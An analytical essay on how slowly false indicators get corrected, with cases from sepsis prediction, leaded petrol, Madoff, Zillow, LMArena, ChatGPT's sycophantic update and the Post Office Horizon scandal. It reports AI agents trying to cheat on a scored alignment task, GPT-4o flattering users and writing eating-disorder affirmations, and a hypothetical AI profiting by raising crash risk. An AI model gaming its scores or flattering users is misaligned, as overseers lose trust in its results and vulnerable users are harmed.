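Epic objected that hospitals were supposed to tune the model before using it. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that the company had overhauled the model, changed its definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before clinical use. In 2024 another Michigan team, led by Fahad Kamran, found that the model scored 0.87 on predictions from the whole hospital stay, but 0.62 on those made before a patient met the criteria for sepsis. The higher score was misleading because, as with the antibiotic input, the later records contained information that a doctor who needed an early warning would not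 yet have.

### Leaded petrol

In 1921, researchers at General Motors discovered that tetraethyl lead stopped engines from knocking, and in February 1923 a filling station in Dayton, Ohio, sold the first leaded petrol. Doctors had known for centuries that lead was poisonous. In October 1924, five workers died after exposure to the additive at a New Jersey refinery. Their symptoms appeared within days, and the cause was clear.

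The danger to everyone else was less clear. After the US Surgeon General held a conference in May 1925, a committee spent several months studying 252 men, many of them drivers and garage workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer experience might reveal chronic disease. It also asked for further public research, but that did not follow, and the industry funded most of the work on the subject for about four decades.

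In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson argued that people in industrial countries carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead. In 1979 Herbert Needleman and colleagues found that children with more lead in their milk teeth scored lower on intelligence tests. American regulators had already begun to reduce the lead in petrol, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters used to control other pollutants. Between 1976 and 1980 the average American's blood lead fell by about 37%, closely following the fall in the use of lead in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

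Wentworth argues that no laboratory test could have revealed the problem, because a test would have had to run for decades on a large population. That is fair for the harm to children's intelligence, since engine tests don't measure it and parents couldn't see a loss of a few points in one child. But it explains only part of the delay. Officials had a serious warning within two years of the first sale, and they could have kept measuring the lead in people's blood without waiting for a generation to grow up. Even after Needleman's study, the American ban took another 17 years.

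Wentworth also considers the objection that anything deadly enough to end humanity would be more obvious than lead, since people would notice the dead bodies. Wentworth replies that the final cause might be obvious while the conditions that made it possible were not. For example, something that slowly made people much more stupid or aggressive could lead to a catastrophe that looked sudden. Wentworth offers this as a possibility and doesn't think this particular story is likely.

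### Alignment research

A flawed result in alignment research may do no harm until the safety of a more capable system depends on it. Suppose researchers invent a test for deception that catches 95 of 100 models they trained to deceive. Developers adopt the test, and for several years no model that passes it causes a disaster. They would see the same record whether the test worked or no model had yet become good enough to beat it. An army in peacetime has a similar problem, because it may wait decades for a war that tests its readiness.

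AI oversight is a wicked learning environment in Hogarth's sense, because researchers learn from systems whose behaviour they can check and then apply the lessons to systems where they can't.

The problem is more pressing now that AI developers want AI to do much of the research. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks they have a real chance of doing so safely. He distinguishes empirical work, in which experiments can quickly prove an idea wrong, from conceptual work, such as arguments about how a far more capable system would behave. Conceptual work is harder to judge because experts often disagree about what good work looks like. Carlsmith suggests that automated empirical research could help people automate conceptual work safely.

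Wentworth is more pessimistic. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (2025) argues that early AIs that do research are more dangerous for their plausible but mistaken solutions, which are more likely than deliberate sabotage, and that developers who can't spot the mistakes will build a stronger system on those solutions.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an experiment in which nine copies of the company's Claude model worked on a problem with a numerical score for how well a strong model can learn from a weaker model's flawed teaching. Human researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and the strong model's full ability, while the AI agents closed 97%. Some of the agents also tried to cheat. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths problem was usually right, and told the strong model to choose that answer and ignore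 its teacher. But when Anthropic tried the agents' best method on one of its production models, it found no statistically significant improvement.

The feedback here was quick because the researchers knew the correct answers, so they could score the work and recognise the cheating, and because they could try the method on a real model straight away. They would have neither advantage if they were testing a way to supervise systems that don't exist yet on problems that people can't solve.

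The table compares the four cases. For Waymo, the times run from the first known event; for Epic, from the first hospital stay in the 2021 study; and for leaded petrol, from the first sale.

| Case | Time until people noticed | Time until correction | Slowest part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo cars in construction zones | 9 days to the company's review (NHTSA) | More than 208 days (Potter) | Acting, because the repairs did not remove the fault |
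| Epic's sepsis model | 30 months to the published test | About 46 months to the reported overhaul | Noticing |
| Leaded petrol | 42 years to Patterson's warning about the general population | 73 years in the United States, 98 worldwide | Noticing, then acting |
| A flawed alignment result | Unknown | Unknown | Probably the appearance of harm |

### Early signals and slow adoption

Sceptics can answer that people can watch for intermediate signals instead of waiting for the final harm. California acted on near misses, and doctors measure lead in children's blood. Alignment researchers can plant a known flaw in a model and see whether their colleagues' methods find it.

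These signals can save years, but each is also an indicator that can diverge from the outcome that matters. In the 1980s doctors gave some heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with such heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. The drugs did suppress them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of the drugs with a placebo, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs died over an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 on the placebo. The trial revealed the mistake because it counted deaths. Nobody can yet run an equivalent trial for methods meant to control AI systems more capable than people.

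The sceptics' other answer is that people adopt AI slowly where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute draws on a list, which they helped compile, of about 50 uses of machine learning to predict individuals' behaviour, such as whether someone will commit a crime. Most rely on simple statistical methods that are decades old. More complex methods are rare, and they found no use of modern ones such as transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots. They say safety is a major reason for the lag, and they expect regulators to impose similar limits as new dangerous uses arise. Their example is the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices that led to new curbs on trading. Automated trading probably played a part in the crash.

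The list is good evidence of caution, but it is weak evidence about slow domains, because the Flash Crash was over within minutes and every trader could see it. Epic's model is a harder case. Hospitals are cautious and closely regulated, yet hundreds adopted the model before anyone published a large outside test. It came with records software they already used, so they had little new to buy or install.

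Adoption also has to be slow relative to the time faults take to appear. A ten-year rollout is cautious if faults appear within a year, but reckless if they take thirty. Leaded petrol took years to spread across the United States, but people took decades to establish how it was harming children.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI cannot quickly acquire knowledge that depends on experiments with people, such as drug trials or tests of economic policy, because society limits such experiments. The same limit applies to the people supervising the AI. If a country needs ten years to find out whether a pension policy works, it needs about as long to find out whether an AI's advice on that policy was good.

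Slow adoption protects alignment research least, because the developers who produce a new method are often its first users and can apply it to their next model immediately. Unlike a cautious hospital, which can wait to see how a tool performs at other hospitals, a developer building the world's most capable system has no one else's results to wait for.

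## Do markets and competitors expose false numbers?

Markets can shorten the wait for feedback because people can act on a loss before it happens. If investors learn today that a drug will fail its trial in three years, the maker's share price can fall today. Lenders can refuse new loans, depositors can withdraw their money, and a rival can offer customers something better. But somebody must first discover the truth and then be able to profit from it before running out of money or patience.

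Short sellers often run into this limit. A short seller borrows a share, sells it, and hopes to buy it back more cheaply before returning it. Suppose false accounts keep a company's shares at $100 when they are worth $20. The short seller stands to make $80 a share, but if borrowing the share costs $20 a year, four years of fees use up the profit. The price might also rise to $180 meanwhile, and the lender would then demand another $80 as security. Even someone certain that the fraud will come out in five years therefore has no reason to bet against it now.

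### How much fraud stays hidden

Corporate fraud often comes to light through people other than investors. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined all the reported frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees, journalists and industry regulators played a larger part in exposing them than did investors, auditors and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator. People were more likely to speak up if they had access to information or the prospect of a financial reward.

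Counting reported frauds doesn't show how many go unreported. The same three economists estimated that number in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (2023) by studying the aftermath of Enron's collapse. The energy company failed in late 2001 in an accounting scandal that also destroyed its auditor, Arthur Andersen. About a fifth of large American public companies had used Andersen and had to find new auditors. The new auditors were afraid of missing another Enron, while journalists and short sellers went looking for one. Nobody had expected this scrutiny, so the companies had no chance to behave better in advance.

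Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before the end of November 2001 and were exposed by the end of 2003. They assumed that the two groups had been equally dishonest and that the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at the former Andersen clients. Under those assumptions, dividing the exposure rate at the other companies by the rate at the former Andersen clients gives the share of fraud that people find in normal times. If fraud is exposed at 3% of the former Andersen clients and 1% of the other companies, people normally find a third of it.

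The actual figure was also about a third (95% confidence interval 24% to 45%). From this, Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of large public companies commit securities fraud in an average year (interval 7% to 14%). They also estimate that 41% misreport their finances in some way beyond clerical error.

The first assumption looks reasonable, since Andersen's clients had not seemed more fraudulent than other companies before the scandal. The second is surely too strong, but any frauds the new auditors missed would make the share found in normal times even lower than a third. The sample is fairly small, with 21 frauds that auditors detected and 168 corrected accounts. "Fraud" here means alleged fraud, because the companies settled out of court and no judge ruled on their intentions.

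Dyck and colleagues found little evidence that the other two-thirds just take longer to come out. If they did, the companies that had escaped the extra scrutiny should have had more old frauds left to expose in the next few years. There was no significant difference between the groups from 2004 to 2006. But they counted frauds without measuring how far each set of accounts was from the truth, so the largest lies may still be the most likely to come out.

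### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, is best known for its automatic estimates of what homes are worth. In 2018 it started Zillow Offers, a programme that used its pricing models to buy homes, which it then repaired and resold. The programme depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead (Fortune, 2021), so the company would discover a bad forecast within about six months.

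A company can lose money buying homes even if its pricing algorithm is accurate on average. Suppose the algorithm prices 100 homes worth $300,000 each, and offers $15,000 too much for half of them and $15,000 too little for the rest. Its average error is zero, but the owners who get low offers sell to someone else and those who get high offers accept, so the company overpays by $15,000 on every home it buys. Economists call this adverse selection. According to Columbia Business School, a valuation error just above 5% can be enough to attract owners of overpriced or problem homes. *Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) analysed the difficulties of this business eleven months before Zillow gave it up. Co-author Amit Seru was not surprised when Zillow did, according to Stanford GSB.

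Zillow aimed to come within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it resold. On its call with investors, Zillow Group (2021) reported a second-quarter margin of 5.76% and forecast a fourth-quarter margin between −5% and −7%. The second-quarter margin already reflected a large forecasting error, but the error made money in a rising market and would have been easy to mistake for skill. Zillow then bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021).

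On 17 October 2021 Bloomberg reported that Zillow had stopped making new offers on homes for the rest of the year. The company blamed a labour shortage. It kept to that explanation for about two weeks, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021), then told investors on 2 November that it would close the home-buying programme. Results published that day by Zillow Group (2021) showed that the home-buying division had lost $422 million before tax in the third quarter, including a $304 million write-down on homes bought for more than Zillow now expected to sell them for. The company expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, and planned to cut a quarter of its staff. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, told investors that the error rate had been "far more volatile than we thought possible", Inman (2021) reported. Full Stack Economics' *How Zillow's homebuying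 scheme lost $881 million* gives a higher total in its title.

This is about as well as market feedback can work. Zillow owned the homes, had to sell them within months, and took the loss itself. Its managers closed the programme while the rest of the company was still sound. But it was also an easy case, because the algorithm was wrong but not built to hide overpayments, and it could not influence what the next buyer would pay.

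### Madoff's fund

Bernard Madoff, a New York financier, ran a Ponzi scheme, in which the operator reports invented profits and uses newer investors' money to pay those who leave. He never had to test his figures by selling anything, so his account statements could show any profit he liked as long as he had enough cash to meet withdrawals.

A competitor detected Madoff's fraud early. Around the end of 1999, a Boston investment firm called Rampart asked its employee Harry Markopolos to copy Madoff's strategy so it could compete for his clients. In *Testimony of Harry Markopolos, CFA, CFE* (2009), Markopolos told Congress that he suspected fraud within five minutes and had proved it mathematically in under four hours. Madoff had reported a loss in only 3 of 87 months, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had fallen in 28 of them. The strategy Madoff claimed to use also needed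 more options, a type of financial contract, than existed on the market.

Markopolos had no good way to profit from this discovery. Madoff's firm had no publicly traded shares to bet against. Rampart already ran a real product slightly similar to Madoff's, but it often lagged the market, so it looked worse to customers comparing returns.

Markopolos's remaining option was to go to the authorities, and he sent the SEC evidence in 2000, 2001, 2005, 2007 and 2008. In November 2005 an SEC examiner, Lamore (2005), told colleagues by email that the informant was "on a fishing expedition" and wanted to make money by uncovering the alleged fraud. But the SEC's reward scheme covered only insider trading, so Markopolos could expect a reward only if Madoff was illegally trading ahead of his customers' orders, which Markopolos considered much less likely than a Ponzi scheme. Markets rely on people who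 hope to profit from exposing false numbers, and this examiner treated that hope as a reason to doubt the informant.

The SEC could have checked whether Madoff's shares existed. In January 2005, an account statement for a fund that fed money to Madoff listed $2.5 billion of shares. The central depository's records showed that he held less than $18 million of them, according to Time's *SEC Internal Review Cites Multiple Failures on Madoff*. After the collapse, a phone call to the depository and a few days' work were enough to establish whether the shares existed. The SEC's internal watchdog concluded that the agency could have uncovered the scheme at any time from June 1992 (SEC OIG, 2009).

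JPMorgan, Madoff's main bank, had invested its own money in funds that fed his scheme. In October 2008 its London staff circulated a memo questioning his returns, and the bank reported its suspicions to British regulators. It then withdrew about $288 million of its roughly $370 million but did not warn American authorities, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, which later brought criminal charges against the bank. The $288 million was money Madoff had taken from his customers. The bank was able to benefit from its suspicions without making them public.

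Most of the investors whose withdrawals ended Madoff's scheme probably did not suspect fraud. Fund managers needed cash in the 2008 financial crisis, and Markopolos thinks they turned to Madoff first because his investments seemed safe and easy to sell. Withdrawal requests came to about $7 billion, according to A&E. Madoff's main bank account held about $5.6 billion in August and $234 million at his arrest on 11 December. The Christian Science Monitor's *JPMorgan to pay up for role in Madoff scheme* puts the balance customers thought they had at about $65 billion and the real balance at about $300 million.

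By then, at least sixteen years after the SEC could first have discovered the fraud, more than 99% of the reported money did not exist. After more than seventeen years of legal work, the Madoff Trustee had distributed $14.799 billion to customers by 24 July 2026. Customers recovered more of their real losses than these figures suggest, because much of the $65 billion was invented profit that nobody had ever paid in.

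### Credit ratings before 2008

Rampart at least stood to gain if investors stopped believing Madoff's numbers. Credit-rating agencies had the opposite incentive before 2008, because they could win business from rivals by offering more flattering ratings.

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay, and AAA is the highest. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominated the rating of securities that banks assembled from home loans. The bank selling a security chose and paid the agency, so it could ask several what rating they expected to give and then hire the most generous. In a 2004 email that Senate investigators later published, an S&P employee complained that S&P had lost a big mortgage deal to Moody's because it had insisted on a larger cushion against losses.

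In a 2011 study, the economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn examined how corporate bond ratings changed as Fitch grew from a minor agency into a serious competitor. They found that as Fitch gained market share, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings that were worse at predicting default. Issuers paid for the ratings in this market, as they did for mortgage securities, though the two kinds of security differ.

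Moody's gave AAA ratings to nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities between 2000 and 2007, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. It eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006. Many buyers had wanted the AAA rating because it was useful to them even if it was wrong. Some funds could hold only highly rated securities, and banks could set aside less capital against them.

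Some traders saw the problem and bet on it. In 2005, Michael Burry, a hedge fund manager in California, began buying contracts that would pay out if mortgage bonds failed. He paid premiums for about two years while the bonds held up, and when his own investors lost patience, he restricted their withdrawals. He eventually made a large profit, but a manager who had let investors leave might have had to give up the bet before it paid out.

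The bets also failed to correct the ratings. To take the other side, banks packaged similar contracts into new securities, and the agencies rated a large share of these AAA too. People who doubted the ratings thus helped create more securities that depended on them. The agencies began mass downgrades in July 2007, when borrowers were already defaulting in large numbers. Taxpayers in several countries later had to rescue banks that had held the securities.

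### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

AI developers compete for places on public leaderboards. In 2025 the most influential was Chatbot Arena, run by an organisation called LMArena. Visitors type a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, and a formula turns the votes into scores.

On 5 April 2025 Meta released its Llama 4 models and advertised an LMArena score of 1417 for one, Maverick, which would have placed it second on the leaderboard. But the score belonged to an "experimental chat version" that Meta had not released. Meta disclosed this in the small print, and within about two days outside researchers noticed it and found that the public model answered differently. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted LMArena's policy as expected, released more than 2,000 of the voting records, and tested the public version in the same way. By 11 April that version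 ranked about 32nd.

A difference of about 30 places was corrected in less than a week. This was possible because Meta had let anyone download the public model, so outsiders could compare it with the one on the leaderboard. They can't do this for a model that stays on its developer's servers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) notes that nothing guarantees that customers get the same version that is on the leaderboard.

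Singh and colleagues' main complaint is that LMArena let some developers test many unreleased models in private and publish only the best score, a practice that took longer to expose. They found 27 private Meta models on the site in March 2025 alone, just before the Llama 4 release. Each score depends partly on luck, because a model meets a limited number of opponents and voters. A developer that publishes the highest of several scores therefore tends to publish a lucky one, even if every vote is honest.

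To test this, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with margins of error of about 20 points. Chance alone could produce that difference, but four other models ranked between them. When they entered two different versions of a second model, the versions scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them. These trials are a better guide than the paper's simulations, for which the reported gain is about 100 points from 10 versions in one passage and about 50 points from 20 versions in another.

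The private tests also gave developers more of the visitors' questions to train on. In another experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on a test made from Arena questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but it improved little on other tasks. A developer could therefore climb the leaderboard without making its model much more useful.

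A competitor uncovered the private testing. Many of the researchers behind the paper work at Cohere, an AI company whose models were also on the leaderboard. They noticed that visitors were seeing Cohere's model less often than its rivals' models, asked LMArena about it in November 2024, and learned of the private testing from the conversations that followed. In December LMArena published a policy that promised consistent treatment. The researchers still saw disparities, so they collected data from the site between January and March and published their paper at the end of April. Cohere had a stake in the dispute, which is probably why the paper exists and is also a reason to read it with care. Other companies already knew about the private tests and had been using them.

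The paper recommends that LMArena publish every score, including those of private models, and limit how many of these models a company can test at once, for example to three. LMArena had already tightened its rules after the Llama 4 episode. It disputed parts of the paper and refused to publish scores for unreleased models, arguing that the public could not try them, but it agreed to revise how it chose which models to show visitors. The false impression about Maverick disappeared within days, but companies continued to choose their best private scores after the practice was exposed.

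### When rivals have a reason to tell the truth

Competitors can correct an indicator only if they have access to the facts and customers are free to switch. Customers must also find out fairly soon what they have bought and want what the indicator is supposed to measure. For example, a bank that needs an AAA label to satisfy its regulator will not pay more for a stricter rating agency.

When all competitors rely on the same faulty indicator, none of them loses customers because of it. Suppose ten AI developers' systems each pass 99% of a standard safety test, but the test misses a common type of failure and the true figure is 90% for all of them. If one developer builds a better test and publishes only its own result, it will appear to fail ten times as often as the other nine. It would do better to test everyone's systems with it, but then all ten would score 90%, and it would have paid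 for a test that won it no customers. A developer has a commercial reason to expose the fault only if it expects to score better than the others, and if all ten trained their systems on the old test, perhaps none of them does.

Competition is even less likely to expose false numbers when the harm falls on outsiders. Buyers of Volkswagen's diesel cars breathed no more of the exhaust than anyone else, so they had little reason to check whether it matched the official test. The sceptics' comparison between misaligned AI and a dishonest employee works only where the employer bears most of the loss. An AI system could earn steady trading profits by taking positions that make a market-wide crash more likely. The profits would be real until the crash, so its owner would have no losses to investigate. Competitors who studied the results would see a successful strategy, and some would copy it.

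## Do ordinary users notice, and are they believed?

Ordinary users can correct a false indicator only if they notice the fault and somebody with the power to fix it believes them. They can report a fault without seeing a company's accounts or owning its shares. Popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, so sceptics can argue that any serious fault will soon reach someone who recognises it.

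### The flattering update to ChatGPT

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, ChatGPT wrote them, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, which cites Bloomberg.

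*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) explains why OpenAI's tests didn't catch the problem before the update was released. The model generally did well on standard sets of questions, including those about its behaviour. In an A/B test, OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users. The users who got the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time.

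OpenAI also asks experienced staff to talk to each new model, which it informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model felt slightly off. The company had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it released the update because users had liked it, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The users' ratings were a poor check on the training because the training had used the same kind of ratings. Among other changes, the update rewarded the model for answers that earned a thumbs-up from users. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Someone with a bad business plan may click the thumbs-up because they enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, and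 that rating won't reflect the loss if the plan takes their savings a year later.

A larger test would not have solved this problem. Suppose 55% of people prefer the flattering answer to the honest one. In a test with 100 people, that result could easily be chance. A test with a million people could make the company almost certain that most users prefer flattery, but it still wouldn't show whether flattery is good for them.

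Public complaints corrected the error because they reached OpenAI by a different route from the ratings. The company watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version for ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users. This took about 24 hours, so the update was gone five days after its release began.

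This is a clear success for the sceptics, but the circumstances helped. The change was sudden, so people could compare the model with the one they had used a week earlier. They could also post absurd answers online, where others could try the same questions. OpenAI had the old version ready and lost little by going back to it. If the same amount of flattery had built up over several updates, users would have had no clear before and after to compare. OpenAI had already released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the previous year.

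Harms from flattering chatbots that developed more slowly took longer to recognise. In 2025, people began to use the term "AI psychosis" for cases in which someone's delusions grew during long conversations with a chatbot. Narayanan and Kapoor point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that many people, themselves included, had expected chatbots to affect mental health, but that the particular form of such harm is much harder to predict. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility, and more families have since sued. Raine died about two weeks before the faulty update, so removing it could not have prevented his death.

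In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. That is about 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate does not show how many of them ChatGPT had harmed, since some would have had these symptoms anyway. A person losing touch with reality would also have trouble reporting that a chatbot agrees with them too much.

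When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many users complained that the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. Some wanted the older model's warmer manner, which was a legitimate preference. The restored model was also not the version that OpenAI had withdrawn in April. But the episode shows that pressure from users can favour a trait that harms some of them.

### Developers who felt faster

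METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how well experienced software developers could judge whether AI was saving them time. Developers judging their own work seem like much better witnesses than the people harmed by flattery, who may have been lonely or ill.

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly allowed or prohibited AI for each task. When AI was allowed, most developers used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude models from early 2025. The researchers also asked outside experts to predict the result.

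| Estimate | Effect of AI on the time a task took |
|---|---|
| 34 economics experts, in advance | 39% shorter |
| 54 machine-learning experts, in advance | 38% shorter |
| The developers, in advance | 24% shorter |
| The developers, after the study | 20% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |

A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI therefore took about 119 minutes with it, while the developers thought it had taken about 80. The trial was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%, so the true effect could have been close to zero. But even a 2% slowdown is far from the 20% saving the developers believed they had made. The trial is better evidence that they misjudged AI's effect than of how much AI slowed them down.

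The developers could estimate task times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 between their predictions and the actual times. They had even recorded the times that Becker and colleagues used to calculate the slowdown. But a developer does each task only once, either with AI or without it, and never finds out how long it would have taken the other way. The difference appears only when someone compares average times across many randomly assigned tasks. The developers were experienced, but they lacked the clear feedback that Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for skilled judgement.

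Screen recordings suggest why the work might have felt faster. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it instructing the AI, waiting for it and checking its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Some said that working with AI took less effort. Becker and colleagues could not establish whether developers were accepting slower work because it was easier, but people could plausibly mistake easier work for faster work.

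These results apply to AI tools from early 2025, used by developers who knew their very large projects extremely well. Becker and colleagues warned that other developers might already be working faster with AI, and that better models could help this group too.

Starting in August 2025, METR tried to repeat the trial with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In results published in February (METR, 2026), tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers (interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the newcomers (15% less to 9% more). METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the speed-up. Some developers refused to join because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in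 two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

The developers' confidence in AI had therefore made it harder to find out whether they were right. People who are sure that a tool saves them hours have a good reason not to work without it, but nobody can measure the saving unless someone does. Similarly, if every department in a company adopts an AI system because its staff are convinced it helps, the company has no department without the system to compare them with.

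METR (2026) later surveyed 349 technical workers, from February to April 2026. Their median estimate was that AI let them do their tasks three times as fast. But when METR asked how much more *valuable* their work had become, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording. Part of the difference may come from tasks that people would otherwise have skipped. A researcher who uses AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten works ten times as fast, but gains little if the chart was never worth ten hours. METR also examined seven people who had given especially high estimates of value. It could see public results in only two cases, and was confident that both people had exaggerated. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

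Beliefs like these can become an oversight indicator. METR (2026) reviewed the research section of a risk report that Anthropic published in February, and objected to the company's use of a staff survey about its models. METR thought the survey gave little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample and its wording, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

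More recent evidence points to real and growing gains. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 300 million work events at 718 firms and found that AI made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. After firms adopted AI agents, colleagues took longer to review new code and asked for revisions to more of it. So a developer can be right about finishing sooner and still not notice the extra work for the colleagues who review the code.

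METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) described a pilot in which everyone had eight hours to make the same program run faster. METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models. People with the newer one, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Giving everyone the same task stopped people from holding back the tasks they wanted AI for. However, the pilot only compared two AI models, and nobody worked without AI.

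METR also spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, using surveys, interviews and internal data on models, computing power and staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. Lorica (2026) explains in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate varied from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the test results. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check this work.

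AI now speeds up a good deal of software work, so what the developers believed in 2025 may since have become true for many of them. That does not make their experience a better measure, because they would probably have given similar answers whether AI was slowing them down or speeding them up.

### The Post Office and its accounts

In the next case, the users were right from the start. British postmasters run local post office branches under contract to the Post Office, a state-owned company. In September 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by a subsidiary of the Japanese technology group Fujitsu. Horizon calculated how much money each branch should have. If a branch had less, the Post Office treated the difference as a loss and held the postmaster liable.

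Horizon had bugs, some of which made losses appear in the accounts when no money was missing. It was not an AI system, and nobody had trained it to produce flattering numbers. Some Fujitsu employees had discovered before the launch that Horizon could show false losses, according to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025). Postmasters began complaining about false figures almost as soon as Horizon reached their branches.

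The Post Office replied that the losses were real. Between 2000 and 2013 it used Horizon's figures to prosecute postmasters and their staff in England and Wales for theft, fraud and false accounting, while public prosecutors brought similar cases in Scotland and Northern Ireland. The inquiry estimates that courts across the United Kingdom convicted about 1,000 people based on Horizon evidence. Thousands more lost their contracts or repaid money that had never been missing, and some went bankrupt. Families told the Post Office that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. The inquiry's chair, Sir Wyn Williams, considers a connection a real possibility but could not establish one.

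Each postmaster could see only one branch's accounts. Many later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having the problem. They also had little chance of proving a fault in court. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and Fujitsu and the Post Office held the technical records that might have provided it.

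The postmasters' responses could even make Horizon look accurate. When a postmaster covered a false loss with personal savings, the accounts balanced again, and a guilty plea gave the Post Office a confession. Williams has little doubt that lawyers advised many defendants to admit false accounting, because a conviction for theft would probably have sent them to prison. Anyone who judged Horizon by the number of repayments and convictions would have thought it more reliable each time a postmaster repaid a false loss or was wrongly convicted.

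The postmasters made progress after they found each other. In 2009 some of them formed the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance, and about 555 people eventually joined a group lawsuit against the Post Office. The High Court gave its main judgment on the Horizon computer system, *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), on 16 December 2019, more than twenty years after the first installations. Henderson Chambers' *High Court critical of approach to evidence in Post Office litigation* (2020) reports that the judge, Peter Fraser, found the version of Horizon in use until 2010 "not remotely robust". Later versions were better, but the first of them had also created false losses.

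By the time of the trial, the technical experts for both sides agreed that Horizon had numerous bugs, but the Post Office still defended it. Computer Weekly reports that Fraser called this "institutional obstinacy", and the Law Gazette quotes him comparing the company's position to "maintaining that the earth is flat".

Williams concluded that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original system could make such errors, yet the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He published this conclusion in July 2025, in the first volume of the inquiry's report, which is mainly about the victims and their compensation. The other five volumes will explain the evidence about who knew what. In July 2026 he was still some months from finishing them (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*).

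Parliament quashed hundreds of the convictions in 2024. By the time the Post Office responded to the inquiry's first volume, 9,100 people had received more than £1.2 billion across all the compensation schemes, according to its *We apologise unreservedly*. The software's reliability may still be in question. Fraser thought the version introduced in 2017 was more reliable. Williams initially assumed the same, but after hearing evidence from Fujitsu and current postmasters, he warned that this assumption might not be wholly justified.

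### What a large number of users can reveal

OpenAI and the Post Office both began by trusting their numbers over people who sensed a fault. OpenAI changed its mind within days, but the Post Office held out for about two decades. ChatGPT's users could show everyone the same fault, while a postmaster with a false loss looked much like one who had stolen the money. Admitting the fault was also easier for OpenAI, which had to withdraw an update. The Post Office would have had to question debts it had collected and convictions it had won, and every new case made the fault harder to admit.

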